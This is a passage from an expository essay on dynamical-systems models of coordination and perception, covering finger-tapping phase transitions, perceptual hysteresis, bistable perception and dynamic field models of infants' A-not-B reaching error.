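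Another rival explanation is that a central clock times the movements. In 1973 Alan Wing and Alfred Kristofferson proposed that a clock in the brain triggers each tap, and the muscles respond after a slightly variable delay. If the clock ticks every 500 milliseconds and one tap comes 20 milliseconds late, the interval before that tap is 520 milliseconds and the interval after it is 480. Long intervals should therefore tend to precede short ones, and in tapping they do. If one clock had to mark every inward movement of either finger, antiphase would need twice as many ticks as the in-phase pattern, which might explain why it fails first. But a central clock doesn't explain why recovery slows down before the switch.

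Both accounts may be right, but about different movements. Rebecca Spencer, Howard Zelaznik and colleagues reported in 2003 that people with damage to the cerebellum timed separate movements poorly but timed continuous circle drawing normally. Tapping also fits the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model less well than wagging does. In *Differing Dynamics of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Coordination* (2015), Kodama, Furuyama and Inamura had ten people tap on a desk while a metronome rose from 1 to 3 beats per second. When people tapped with one finger of each hand, the two patterns did not differ significantly in stability. Ten people are too few to show that the patterns are equally stable. Touching the desk may also help steady both patterns, and the model doesn't include touch.

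### Matching muscles or perceived symmetry

With both palms facing down, the in-phase pattern uses matching muscles in the two hands and also looks symmetrical. Haken, Kelso and Bunz had described the pattern in terms of matching muscles. In 2001 Franz Mechsner and colleagues separated muscle matching from visual symmetry by having people turn one palm up, so that matching muscles moved the fingers in parallel and mirror-image movement needed different muscles in each hand. As people sped up, they still tended to slip into mirror-image movement.

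In another of their experiments, people turned two cranks hidden under a table, each driving a visible flag. Gears made one flag turn at a different rate from its crank, so the flags went round together only if the hands turned in a ratio of four to three. Almost nobody can produce that ratio deliberately, but people managed it by watching the flags and making them move symmetrically. Mechsner and colleagues concluded that people organise such movements around what they perceive, and that muscle activity follows from this.

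Dynamicists had already found something similar. Carson, Goodman and colleagues asked four people to move the wrist and ankle on the same side of the body in time with a metronome, with the palm up or down (*Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in Rhythmic Coordination of Ipsilateral Hand*, 1995). Turning the palm over changes which wrist muscles lift the hand. The stability of the coordination depended on whether the hand and foot moved in the same direction in space, and was not determined by which muscles were paired.

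Supporters of the model can therefore reply that the equation has no term for muscles. It describes a relative phase, and experiments have to establish which movements count as in phase. But this reply weakens the theory. In the crank experiment the stable relative phase was between the flags, and if researchers can decide after the experiment which relative phase matters, they will always be able to find one that fits. They need to identify the collective variable in one task and then use it to predict behaviour in another.

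Critics also doubt that perception is the whole explanation. Jean-Jacques Temprado, Stephan Swinnen and colleagues reported in 2003 that using matching muscles and the direction of movement in space both affect stability. Spencer, Richard Ivry and colleagues tested two people who had lost feeling in one or both arms. Their hands stayed coupled when they drew circles, even when they could not see them, which suggests that signals inside the brain link the two hands without help from the senses. Mechsner could answer that people also organise movements around imagined results. That is possible, but it makes his theory harder to test, since nobody can observe the imagined symmetry directly.

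### Coupling between two people

In *Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in the Visual Coordination of Rhythmic Movements* (Schmidt, Carello and Turvey, 1990), pairs of seated people each swung a lower leg while watching their partner's. They kept a common tempo and swung their legs either together or alternately. Swinging together was more stable, and as the pace rose, pairs who had started by alternating switched to it. The switches showed hysteresis and critical fluctuations, as they do within one person. Two people share no nerves or muscles, so visual coupling alone can be enough to produce a bifurcation.

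This result is consistent with Mechsner's account as well as Kelso's, since watching another person's leg is a perceptual task. Geoffrey Bingham and colleagues found a similar ordering in people who only watched two moving dots. These observers judged in-phase motion the steadiest, antiphase less steady, and patterns halfway between the most variable, even when those patterns were perfectly regular. Visual coupling may favour in-phase and antiphase motion because people see them most clearly.

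Two people usually differ in the tempo they prefer, as an arm and a leg do. The extended model represents this difference by adding a constant to the rate of change:

dφ/dt = δ − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the in-phase attractor moves by about 4 degrees and the antiphase attractor by about 11, so the less stable pattern should shift further. If δ is large enough, no attractor remains and the relative phase never settles. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments on unlike limbs agree with these predictions.

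Pairs of walkers do not switch between in-phase and antiphase coordination as bifurcation theory predicts. As Kodama and colleagues recount, Niek van Ulzen and colleagues had people walk side by side on a treadmill and found the two patterns equally stable at every speed. Differences in the walkers' preferred stride rates did not shift their relative phase systematically either. Weak coupling might explain this, since walkers can ignore each other. But in a second study, van Ulzen and colleagues made pairs pay attention to each other by asking them to keep particular relative phases, and the results still fitted the theory poorly. Both patterns attracted nearby relative phases without a metronome, but only the in-phase pattern did when a metronome set the pace. Weak coupling is a convincing explanation for such failures only if researchers can measure its strength separately from the relative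 phases it is supposed to explain.

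## Does perception settle into attractors?

Experimenters can record the relative phase of two fingers with a camera, but they have to ask people what they see or hear. This complicates the usual test for attractors in perception, hysteresis, because people can be slow to change their answers as well as their perceptions.

### Apparent motion

When two nearby lights flash in turn, people see one light jumping back and forth, an illusion called apparent motion. In a motion quartet, spots appear at two diagonally opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle, then at the other two, and the two pairs keep alternating. People see the spots moving either up and down or from side to side, never both at once. They tend to see the motion with the shorter path, so the control parameter is the rectangle's height divided by its width, and high values favour horizontal motion.

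Howard Hock, Kelso and Schöner used these quartets in a 1993 experiment, which *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits* (Hock and Schöner, 2010) describes in detail. In ascending trials, the ratio rose in steps of 0.25 from 0.5, where people see vertical motion. In descending trials, it fell from 2.0, where people see horizontal motion. If observers had pressed a key when the motion changed, the ratio would have kept changing while they decided, and the delay would have looked like hysteresis. So would a habit of repeating the last answer. The researchers therefore presented the different kinds of trial in random order, stopped each trial after one to six steps, and only then asked observers whether the motion had changed at any point.

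The effect was clear in one observer's results. The motion stayed horizontal on every descending trial that ended at a ratio of 1.25, but usually stayed vertical on ascending trials that ended at the same ratio.

Observers might also have inferred from the length of a trial that the motion must have changed. To prevent this, Hock and colleagues in 1997 made all trials equally long by repeating the first stimulus as often as necessary. They used two spots that stayed visible while one grew brighter and the other dimmer, which looks like motion if the change is large enough. When trials ended at the middle of the range of brightness changes, one observer still saw motion on 90 per cent of descending trials and still saw none on 58 per cent of ascending ones.

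Another possibility is that people are uncertain for a while and wait until they are sure. In 2005 Hock and colleagues asked observers in some blocks of trials whether the original motion had disappeared, and in others whether the alternative had appeared. When observers judged which of two paths was longer, the first percept disappeared well before the second appeared, because the paths looked equal for a while. With motion quartets, both changes happened at the same aspect ratio.

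Observers always reported persistence by answering "no", so a general reluctance to say "yes" could still be mistaken for hysteresis. But this reluctance would have had to hide nearly every switch at 1.25, which seems unlikely because vertical and horizontal motion look so different. The quartets are good evidence that one stimulus can support two stable percepts.

Hock and Schöner explain this with motion detectors that excite one another. In their model, a detector's activity rests at −8 and a stimulus adds an amount S. Once activity rises above 0, feedback adds another 6, and the observer sees motion if activity is above 2. At S = 7, activity can settle at −1 without feedback or at 5 with it. Without noise, an observer who already sees motion keeps seeing it until S falls to 4, but one who doesn't will not see it until S reaches 8. Without feedback, motion would appear and disappear at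 the same value, S = 10. Hock and Schöner accept that some judgements, such as detecting a dim light, may work without feedback, and expect no hysteresis in those cases.

### From "say" to "stay"

Listeners hear a recording of "say" as "stay" if it has a long enough silent gap after the *s*. Speech researchers usually play such sounds in random order, which hides any effect of order. Tuller, Case and colleagues (1994), in *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Speech Categorization*, instead lengthened the gap from 0 to 76 milliseconds in 4-millisecond steps and then shortened it again, or did the reverse. Listeners pressed a key for "say" or "stay" after every sound.

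The listener may switch at the same gap in both directions (a fixed boundary), switch late each time (hysteresis), or switch early each time (contrast). Tuller, in *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes*, reports that hysteresis and contrast occurred equally often and that a fixed boundary was much rarer. Riley and Holden describe the finding only as hysteresis, which leaves out the equally common contrast.

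The distinction matters because two attractors alone predict hysteresis but not contrast. Tuller and colleagues modelled the percept with dx/dt = −k + x − x³, which is the earlier two-valley equation with h = −k. To produce contrast as well, they made k depend on what the listener had already heard. Each step in the gap tilts the landscape more in the second half of a run than in the first, so the listener can switch back early.

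Because the model can produce all three results, fitting them gives it little support. But it also predicted that repeating one sound would cause more switches near the boundary than far from it, and a second experiment confirmed this. The model also implies that the last sound in a run should seem a better example of its word than the identical sound at the beginning. Earlier research suggested the opposite, because listeners who hear one syllable repeatedly become less likely to report it. *Evaluation of a dynamical model of speech perception* (Case, Tuller and colleagues, 1994) set out the model's prediction, using listeners' ratings to measure stability. According to Tuller, a study published the following year found higher ratings at the end of the run, whichever direction the run had taken.

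Response bias is a more serious problem here than with the quartets. The listeners answered after every sound, so a habit of repeating the last answer would look like hysteresis, and anticipating the change would look like contrast. A mixture of the two would also make fixed boundaries rare. The goodness ratings are harder to explain by response bias, but they are opinions and could have their own biases.

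Carter, Buder and Bidelman (2022), in *Nonlinear dynamics in auditory cortical activity reveal the neural basis*, repeated the comparison with seven vowels between "oo" and "ah". Nine of the 15 listeners showed hysteresis, four showed contrast and two showed neither. The average boundary did not shift significantly. About 320 milliseconds after a vowel started, brain recordings began to differ with the order of the sounds. According to them, the brain sorts speech sounds into categories within about 150 milliseconds, so order may affect a later stage, perhaps the decision about what to report.

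Order effects also occur beyond single syllables. *The interaction between competition, learning and habituation dynamics in speech perception* found them with two French words that differ by a *t*, and responses were slower and more variable near the point where listeners switched from one word to the other. In *Categorization of Ambiguous Sentences as a Function of a Changing Prosodic Parameter*, Raczaszek, Tuller and colleagues (1999) used the sentence "Pat or Kate and Bob will come", which can mean that Bob is certain to come or that Pat may come alone. When they changed the timing of the words step by step, listeners tended to keep the meaning they had started with.

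Contrast is also common in vision. In *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018) showed people nine drawings of a cube whose orientation gradually became ambiguous and then reversed, and nine versions of the Mona Lisa with differently curved mouths. The cubes produced hysteresis, and the faces produced contrast of about the same size. Liaci and colleagues attribute the hysteresis to priming, in which a percept becomes more likely to recur, and the contrast to adaptation, in which it becomes less likely to. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the cubes would cause priming and the faces adaptation.

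Newer experiments are designed to separate the effect of the last stimulus from that of the last answer. In *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, people looking for a target tended to repeat their previous answer. They were also less likely to report a target if they had just been shown one, though this effect was smaller. *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses* found that one judgement of duration affected the next only when people did the same task twice in a row. *Retention interval modulates motion-history biases in visual motion perception* attributes the bias towards earlier motion to a mixture of perception, memory and response habits.

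These findings make it risky to infer two perceptual attractors from hysteresis in answers alone. *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature* found hysteresis in how people reach around an obstacle. When the obstacle moved steadily to one side between trials, people kept reaching around it the same way as before, although what they saw was not ambiguous. A simple delay in responding is easier to rule out as the cause of hysteresis. In *Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation*, listeners heard alternating tones as either one stream or two. Hysteresis was strongest where the sounds were most ambiguous, whereas a uniform delay should have affected the whole range equally.

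### Two populations in competition

Some percepts switch even though the stimulus does not change. A wire-frame drawing called the Necker cube seems to reverse in depth every few seconds. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and people see first one and then the other.

Most models of this assume two populations of neurons, one for each percept, that inhibit each other. *Alternative female and male developmental trajectories in the dynamic balance* uses a standard version, which for the first population is:

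τᵣ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + F(I − βr₂ − φa₁ + n₁)

τₐ da₁/dt = −a₁ + r₁

The equations for the second population are the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. The firing rate r₁ lies between 0 and 1, and F rises from near 0 for negative input to near 1 for positive input. I is the input from the stimulus, β is the strength of inhibition, and n₁ is noise. The variable a₁ is the population's adaptation, a kind of fatigue that builds up while the population is active and weakens it by φa₁. The time constant τᵣ is short and τₐ is long.

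If I = 0.6, β = 1, and we treat F as a sudden step from 0 to 1, the second population receives at most 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 while the first is active, so it stays silent. What happens next depends on φ.

If φ = 0.8, the first population's input reaches zero when a₁ reaches 0.75. That population then stops firing and no longer inhibits the second, so the percept changes. With τₐ at 2 seconds and no noise, the percept switches every 2.2 seconds. The system is then on a limit cycle, and neither percept is an attractor.

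If φ = 0.4, the first population still receives an input of 0.2 when fully adapted, so without noise it would stay active indefinitely. Both percepts are then attractors, and only noise can cause a switch. Adaptation still lowers the smallest disturbance that can end a percept, from about 0.6 when the percept begins to 0.2 when the population is fully adapted.

### What the dominance times show

Researchers can test these possibilities by measuring how long each percept lasts. A noiseless oscillator would produce equal durations. Chance escapes from an attractor that never weakened would produce an exponential distribution, in which the shortest durations are the most common and the standard deviation equals the mean. Measured durations usually have a standard deviation of about half the mean, with few very short percepts and a tail of long ones. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter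 of 4 has these properties, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √4.

Rubén Moreno-Bote, John Rinzel and Nava Rubin argued in 2007 that such irregularity suggests noise drives the switching between attractors, and that adaptation only makes switches more likely. In 2009 Asya Shpiro and colleagues, including all three, varied the strengths of noise and adaptation in several models. They could match both the average duration of percepts and its variability only near the boundary between noise-driven and adaptation-driven switching. It is therefore fair to describe the switching as largely driven by noise, provided that adaptation keeps a substantial role.

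Successive durations provide another way to test whether adaptation or noise causes switching. Suppose that in the oscillator with φ = 0.8 a disturbance ends one percept after 1 second instead of 2.2. The other population has had less time to recover, so the next percept lasts only about 1.6 seconds. *An alternating renewal process describes the buildup of perceptual segregation* therefore treats strong correlations between successive durations as a sign of switching by adaptation, and weak ones as a sign of switching by noise. In people the correlations are usually weak. Raymond van Ee found in 2009 that they were small but reliably positive, and suggested that the noise acts on adaptation itself.

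*Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity* fitted a family of such models to 24 datasets from different observers and displays, and the fits for 21 of them fell in the same narrow range, a short distance from the bifurcation. *A Common Neurodynamical Mechanism Could Mediate Externally Induced and Intrinsically Generated Transitions* (Panagiotaropoulos, Kapoor and colleagues, 2013) constrained a similar model with recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, and also placed rivalry on the noise-driven side of the boundary. But the balance between adaptation and noise may depend on the stimulus. *Levelt's laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete* attributes switching mainly to adaptation for high-contrast images and to noise for faint ones.

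All of these fits assume two competing populations, but dominance times can't establish that this model is right. A gamma distribution with a shape of 4 would also arise if four random events had to happen in sequence. Gigante, Mattia and colleagues (2009), in *Bistable Perception Modeled as Competing Stochastic Integrations at Two Levels*, propose a similar process, in which many small populations flip at random until enough of them favour the other percept. *Buildup and bistability in auditory streaming as an evidence accumulation process* reproduces the durations for alternating tones with accumulators that do not compete.

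The simple model wrongly predicts what people see when the stimulus is interrupted. The population that was active before a short blank is more adapted, so the other should dominate when the stimulus returns. Brascamp, Knapen and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Timescale Perceptual History Resolves Visual Ambiguity*, note that people tend to see the same percept on many presentations in a row. They found that which percept appeared depended on a much longer history than the latest percept. The model therefore needs a slower memory that favours earlier percepts, in addition to adaptation, which works against them.

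### Switching as sampling

Samuel Gershman, Edward Vul and Joshua Tenenbaum offered a different explanation in 2012. They assumed that the brain infers what scene caused its input. When the two eyes disagree, the probability distribution over possible scenes has two peaks. The brain cannot calculate the whole distribution, so it draws samples from it, each a small random change from the last, and people see the current sample. The samples stay near one peak for a while, then cross to the other. The model represents many neighbouring points in the image, so the percept changes only when enough of them have changed, and the times between changes resemble a gamma distribution too.

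The attractor and sampling accounts overlap. A noisy state moving in a landscape of height V spends time at each point in proportion to e^(−2V/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, so its positions over time are samples from a probability distribution. Attractor dynamics might therefore be how the brain does the sampling. The accounts make different predictions only when a theorist specifies which distribution the brain samples from, or denies that the process has any memory beyond its current state.

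In 2011, Moreno-Bote, David Knill and Alexandre Pouget tested whether the time people spend seeing each interpretation of an ambiguous image follows the rules of probability. They showed people two overlapping gratings, either of which could appear to be in front, and varied two cues to depth. If each cue alone makes the same grating appear in front 70 per cent of the time, the rules imply that both together should do so 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) of the time, or about 84 per cent. The proportions of time people reported seeing each grating in front fitted this prediction. Attractor models need not follow the rule in general, but the study showed that an attractor network can do so if its inputs represent probabilities and add up in the right way. The finding therefore limits which attractor models are plausible but does not rule them all out.

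Memory separates sampling from mutual inhibition with adaptation more clearly. David Alais and colleagues reported in 2010 that as a period of dominance went on, people became worse at detecting faint changes in the image they could see and better at detecting changes in the suppressed one. This favours mutual inhibition with adaptation, because in a sampler without adaptation the dominant image does not gradually weaken before a switch. Explaining why percepts repeat after a blank also requires memory. Neither result refutes sampling in general, since Rashmi Sundareswara and Paul Schrater had already proposed a sampling model in 2008 that kept a fading record of earlier samples. But adding both memory and fatigue makes a sampler much less simple.

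### The path of the hand

In 2005, Michael Spivey, Marc Grosjean and Günther Knoblich looked for the settling process. People heard a word such as "candle" and moved a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to the matching picture in one of the top corners. The picture in the other corner had either a similar name, such as "candy", or a different one, "jacket". When the names were similar, the average path bent further towards the wrong picture. The amount of bending did not fall into two groups, as it might have if people had sometimes gone straight to the target and sometimes started towards the wrong picture and turned back. Spivey and colleagues concluded that both words were partly active and that the hand's movement reflected the competition between them as it unfolded.

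Robrecht van der Wel and colleagues objected in 2009 that two discrete movements could produce the same curve. Suppose the hand first heads straight up between the pictures, and the brain adds a smooth sideways movement lasting half a second once the person has decided. If the decision comes 200 milliseconds after the start, the hand has covered 68 per cent of the sideways distance by 500 milliseconds. If a similar name delays the decision to 350 milliseconds, the hand has covered only 16 per cent by then. The second path runs closer to the wrong picture even though nothing has pulled the hand towards it.

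The absence of two groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two equally common kinds of movement each follow a bell curve of the same width, their combined distribution has a single peak unless their averages differ by more than two standard deviations.

Later researchers therefore looked at single trials. Dirk Wulff, Pascal Kieslich and colleagues sorted individual paths by shape in a task where people classified animals, including awkward cases such as the whale, which looks like a fish. They found nearly straight paths, gentle curves and sharp reversals, so the smooth average described only some of the movements. Kieslich and colleagues also found that the mix of shapes depends on the set-up, including how the trial starts and whether people must click on their answer. The gentle curves are consistent with a continuous pull, but an average curve can't show that one exists.

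Bidelman and Carter (2023), in *Continuous dynamics in behavior reveal interactions between perceptual warping in categorization*, combined mouse tracking with the test for order effects. They played 29 listeners the "oo" to "ah" vowels, either in random order or in sequence from one end to the other. When the vowels were in sequence, listeners responded faster and kept the mouse closer to the answer they finally chose. Bidelman and Carter interpret this as a stronger attraction to the vowel categories. But they measured the mouse paths for the two vowels at the ends of the range, and a listener who has heard the series step towards "ah" can guess what is coming and move the mouse towards that answer early.

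If the pull on the hand grew steadily with the similarity of the names, on individual trials and before any correction, a single late decision could not easily explain it. This would still not demonstrate attractors, because a process that only adds up evidence for each word could guide the hand the same way without having any stable states.

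## Why infants reach to the wrong place: three models compared

A reach can depend on earlier reaches as well as on what a person sees or hears. Dynamicists have studied this most closely in infants, using a hiding game that Jean Piaget devised to test what infants understand about objects.

An experimenter shows an infant a box with two wells, puts a toy in one of them (A) and covers both. After a few seconds the experimenter pushes the box within reach, and the infant usually uncovers A and takes the toy. They repeat this several times. Then the experimenter hides the toy in the other well (B) while the infant watches. Many infants between 8 and 12 months old reach to A again, a mistake psychologists call the A-not-B error.

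### Objects, memory and inhibition

Piaget concluded that infants of this age do not yet fully understand that an object exists independently of what they do with it. Later experiments made this doubtful. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon reported that infants as young as three and a half months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden object that should have stopped it. Yet infants don't retrieve hidden objects until about eight months. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues set out to explain this gap in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997).

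Adele Diamond proposed that infants may know where the toy is and still fail to act on that knowledge. They have to remember B during the delay and hold back a reach to A they have just practised. Infants err less when there is no delay, and by 12 months they can cope with delays of up to 10 seconds. Diamond also noticed that infants often looked at B before reaching to A, although other researchers have found that infants mostly look where they reach.

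Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, point to a 1984 finding that infants make the error even when the toy lies in full view at B. This is a problem both for Piaget's explanation and for any that relies on a lapse of memory, because nothing is hidden and the infants have no location to remember.

### Latent and active traces

*Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (Munakata, 1998) reproduced the error with a connectionist network that has two kinds of memory. Latent traces are changes in connection strengths left by earlier trials, while active traces are activity that continues after the toy is out of sight because the network's units feed back on one another.

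Each A trial strengthens the connections that lead to a reach to A. On the B trial, seeing the toy at B activates the units for B, but this activity fades during the delay, and the strengthened connections then favour A. Munakata modelled development by strengthening the feedback that sustains this activity. If the activity for B lasts through the delay, it outweighs the bias towards A, so the network needs no separate mechanism for inhibition.

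### An A trial and a B trial in a dynamic field

Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith put forward the dynamic field model in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001). They argued that the error comes from looking, planning, reaching and remembering, and not from a faulty concept of objects. Their model has a level of activation, u, for every direction x in which the infant might reach:

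τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + R + S(x) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′)) dx′

R is the resting level to which activation returns without input, and S(x) is the input for direction x. The integral adds up the effects of all other directions. The function f is close to 0 when activation is well below a threshold of zero and close to 1 when it is well above, so only directions near or above the threshold affect the others. The function w determines whether they help or hinder:

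w(d) = 2e^(−d²/200) − 1

The interaction between two directions is positive when they are less than about 12 units apart and negative when they are farther apart. A and B are 100 units apart, so strong activation at one suppresses the other.

The input comes from three sources. The lids on the wells provide a constant task input at A and B. The experimenter's hiding or waving adds a brief cue at one of them. Earlier reaches leave a memory trace, which builds up slowly wherever activation was above the threshold.

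The values below come from a corrected version in *How infants' reaches reveal principles of sensorimotor decision making* (Dineva and Schöner, 2018), in which pushing the box within reach raises activation everywhere by 9. The simplified calculation leaves out random fluctuations and all effects of one direction on another until the box arrives.

| Activation after a 3-second delay | First A trial: at A | First A trial: at B | First B trial: at A | First B trial: at B |
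|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting level | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Lids | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remainder of the cue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Memory trace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boost | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

On the first A trial, the cue adds 10 to the activation at A. The time constant τ is one second, so after three seconds only 10 × e^(−3), or about 0.5, remains. The boost then brings both locations close to the threshold, with A slightly ahead. A is at −0.5, where the function f is 0.32, and B is at −1, where f is 0.18, so A suppresses B more than B suppresses A. Activation around A also reinforces itself, and the small lead grows into a tall peak at A while B becomes inactive. This peak is the decision to reach to A. It is also an attractor, and it adds to the memory trace at A for as long as it lasts.

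The boost is a control parameter. Before the boost, the field's only attractor is a low pattern of activation without a peak. The boost causes a bifurcation in which that attractor disappears, so a peak has to form somewhere. Because A's lead is only 0.5, a random fluctuation can put the peak at B instead.

By the first B trial, six reaches to A have brought the memory trace there close to its maximum of 1. The cue at B has again faded to 0.5, so the peak forms at A, which is the A-not-B error. With no delay, the cue would still be at 10 and the peak would form at B. In this simplified calculation, the cue becomes weaker than the memory trace after about 2.3 seconds.

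Dineva and Schöner model older infants by raising the resting level. At −9, the peak that the cue produces sustains itself after the cue is gone, and the simulated infant reaches correctly after every delay tested.

In both models, a slowly built memory that favours A competes with fading activity that favours B, and the activity lasts longer as infants develop. Both also make the unusual prediction that infants who have only just begun to reach should make fewer errors than slightly older ones, because their reaches to A leave a weaker trace. If the error came from an immature concept or a poor memory, the youngest infants should make the most errors. Researchers later found that infants of about five months do tend to reach correctly to B, which is good evidence for both models but doesn't help to choose between them.

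A sandbox task distinguishes the models better, because a child can search anywhere in the sand. Anne Schutte and John Spencer found in 2002 that when three-year-olds had repeatedly found a toy at A, they searched for a toy hidden at B in a place shifted towards A. A dynamic field can produce this shift because a peak of activation can drift through the directions between two locations. Munakata's network has one unit for each location and would need more units to produce it.

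### Taking away the toy

In 1999 Smith, Thelen and colleagues ran the task without a toy. The experimenter waved the lid at A, put it back and, after a delay, let the infant reach. After several such trials the experimenter waved the lid at B. Infants still reached to A, as about 80 per cent of infants between 8 and 10 months do in the usual version with a toy. Because no toy was hidden, their error could not have been a mistake about where a toy was.

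Smith and colleagues also found that infants who sat for the A trials and stood on a parent's lap for the B trials mostly reached correctly. Dineva and Schöner's data include 31 infants from this research whose reaching conditions changed between the A and B trials. Standing up should not improve an infant's concept of objects, but it makes the next reach a different movement from the practised one. The result therefore supports the general idea that the error depends on a memory of movement. It is weaker support for the field equation, which has no term for posture, so a modeller has to add the assumption that standing up weakens the memory trace's effect.

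The version without a toy may also measure something slightly different. When experimenters added strong visual markers to the two locations, infants made fewer errors with hidden toys but more with lids alone. A single mechanism might explain both results if the markers strengthened different inputs in the two tasks. But the results could also mean that infants searching for a toy have to update a representation of where it is, while infants picking up a lid don't.

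Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009), in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, tested the competition between cue and memory more directly. They used lids that all looked plain brown when lying on the box but had different undersides, which infants saw only when the experimenter waved them. The 108 nine-month-olds had six A trials and two B trials. Eighteen infants took part in each combination of underside and delay, and these are the shares of their B-trial reaches that went to A:

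| Underside of the lid | No delay | 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 78% | 69% |
| Coloured stripes and dots | 39% | 81% |
| Flashing lights | 39% | 33% |

Before the experiment, simulations of the field model predicted that infants would reach to the wrong place even without a delay if the cue was weak, and would reach correctly after a delay if it was strong. Both predictions held. The first is particularly useful because earlier studies had found no errors without a delay, and many psychologists had concluded that the error requires forgetting.

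The simulations also predicted that, without a delay, errors would become gradually rarer as the cue got stronger. With a delay, errors would stay common until the cue was strong enough to create a self-sustaining peak, and then drop suddenly. The delay column is consistent with this, but three cues are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep one, and nobody knows how strong flashing lights are on the model's scale. The no-delay column fits less well. Even with flashing lights, 6 of the 18 infants reached to A both times, although a strong, fresh cue should have given B a large lead.

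### Errors that lead to more errors

Infants sometimes reach to B on an A trial, even though nothing has happened at B. Dineva and Schöner call these reaches spontaneous errors and used them to correct a fault in the 2001 model.

In that model, the young infant's field had no peak at the end of the delay. The modellers took the direction with the highest activation as the infant's choice, so the choice had no effect on the field. Only the earlier peak produced by the cue left a memory trace, so the model stored where the cues had been rather than where the infant had reached. Dineva and Schöner call this a conceptual mistake, which they noticed years after publication. It was awkward for dynamicists because the model needed someone outside the system to decide when to read the field and how to act on it, much like the executive in van Gelder's imagined computer-controlled engine.

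They find the same fault in Munakata's network. The modeller converts the relative activity of two output units into a probability of reaching to each side, and the resulting choice doesn't affect what the network learns. Neither model can produce a trial on which the infant doesn't reach, because the modeller always gets a choice of one side or the other.

In the 2018 version, the peak forms within the field and leaves its own trace, so a spontaneous error should make another one more likely and weaken the later tendency to return to A. To test this, Dineva and Schöner pooled the reaches of 317 infants from six datasets and analysed the 286 who had reached on every trial. Although they describe the infants as six to seven months old, the pool includes all 108 of Clearfield and colleagues' nine-month-olds, so the two tests of the model are not independent.

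Infants made spontaneous errors on about 20 per cent of A trials. The rate was about twice as high immediately after an infant's first error. About half the infants made no spontaneous errors, and most of these reached to A on the first B trial. Infants who made one to four were equally likely to reach to A or B, and those who made five or six reached to B.

Errors would also cluster if some infants preferred one side. Dineva and Schöner tested this possibility by giving each simulated infant a fixed probability of reaching to B. First errors should then become rarer from trial to trial, because the infants who prefer B make theirs early. In the real data, first errors became more common up to the fourth trial and then rarer.

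This rules out a fixed preference alone, but not a preference combined with the effect of training. On the first three A trials, the experimenter placed the lid at A slightly closer to the infant to encourage reaches there. As this help diminished, infants who preferred B would have been increasingly likely to reach there, so first errors could have risen and then fallen without one reach affecting the next. An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by choosing infants at random and leading them to reach to B once during the A trials.

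Dineva and Schöner report spontaneous errors on 19 per cent of A trials with training and 39 per cent without it, though the individual reaches they list for the 12 untrained infants give an error rate of 49 per cent. Five of the 12 reached to B on the first trial. Most infants then kept largely to the side where they had started. Much of what looks like following the cue on A trials may therefore be a response to the nearer lid, at least when there is no toy.

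The new model fits these patterns fairly well, but the strengths of its inputs were adjusted by hand until it did. The model, which leaves out distraction and tiredness, also fails to reach on only about 1 trial in 300, whereas 31 of the 317 infants missed at least one of their eight trials.

More practice at A doesn't always produce more errors. When Stuart Marcovitch and colleagues gave infants 1, 6 or 11 A trials, the infants reached correctly to B after one trial and tended to err after six, but erred less after eleven. In *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* (2022), Aerdker, Feng and Schöner acknowledge that the earlier field model can't explain this, and propose that repeated reaching also builds an inhibitory trace, which eventually makes the practised movement less attractive.

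In a different task, designed to test for a trace that opposes repetition, 76 toddlers slid a lever that played music. They moved it less and less over repeated trials, then more again when it had to go in a new direction. This is independent evidence that infants tire of a particular movement. But a model with one trace that favours repetition and another that opposes it can fit many results, unless experiments also establish how fast each trace grows.

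### The person hiding the toy

All these models treat the experimenter as a source of cues to a location. József Topál and colleagues suggested in 2008 that infants think the experimenter is teaching them something. An adult who makes eye contact, smiles and talks to an infant while repeatedly hiding a toy at A might seem to be showing that such toys belong at A.

As Dunn and Bremner describe the experiment, 81 per cent of infants made the error when the experimenter communicated with them in this way. The rate was 48 per cent when the experimenter sat sideways and neither looked at them nor spoke, and 41 per cent when a curtain hid the experimenter. The differences are large, but guessing would also produce an error rate of about half. Dunn and Bremner suspect that an adult who suddenly ignores an infant, or toys that move without a visible person, could distract infants enough to make them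 search at random.

John Spencer, Dineva and Smith replied that distraction could have the opposite effect. If a friendly face draws attention away from the wells, infants will encode the toy's location more weakly when the experimenter communicates, and the memory of reaching to A will outweigh the cue at B. They simulated a dynamic field with this assumption and reproduced Topál and colleagues' results. The simulation shows that the results don't require infants to infer that they are being taught, but it doesn't show where the infants were attending.

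Dunn and Bremner kept the friendly experimenter and varied only the direction of gaze. They tested 48 nine-month-olds in three groups of 16, with five A trials and a five-second delay. On B trials, the experimenter looked straight ahead for one group, at B for another and at A for the third.

| Experimenter's gaze on B trials | Infants correct on the first B trial | Average number of errors on B trials |
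|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3 of 16 | 2.75 |
| At B | 6 of 16 | 1.31 |
| At A | 4 of 16 | 3.00 |

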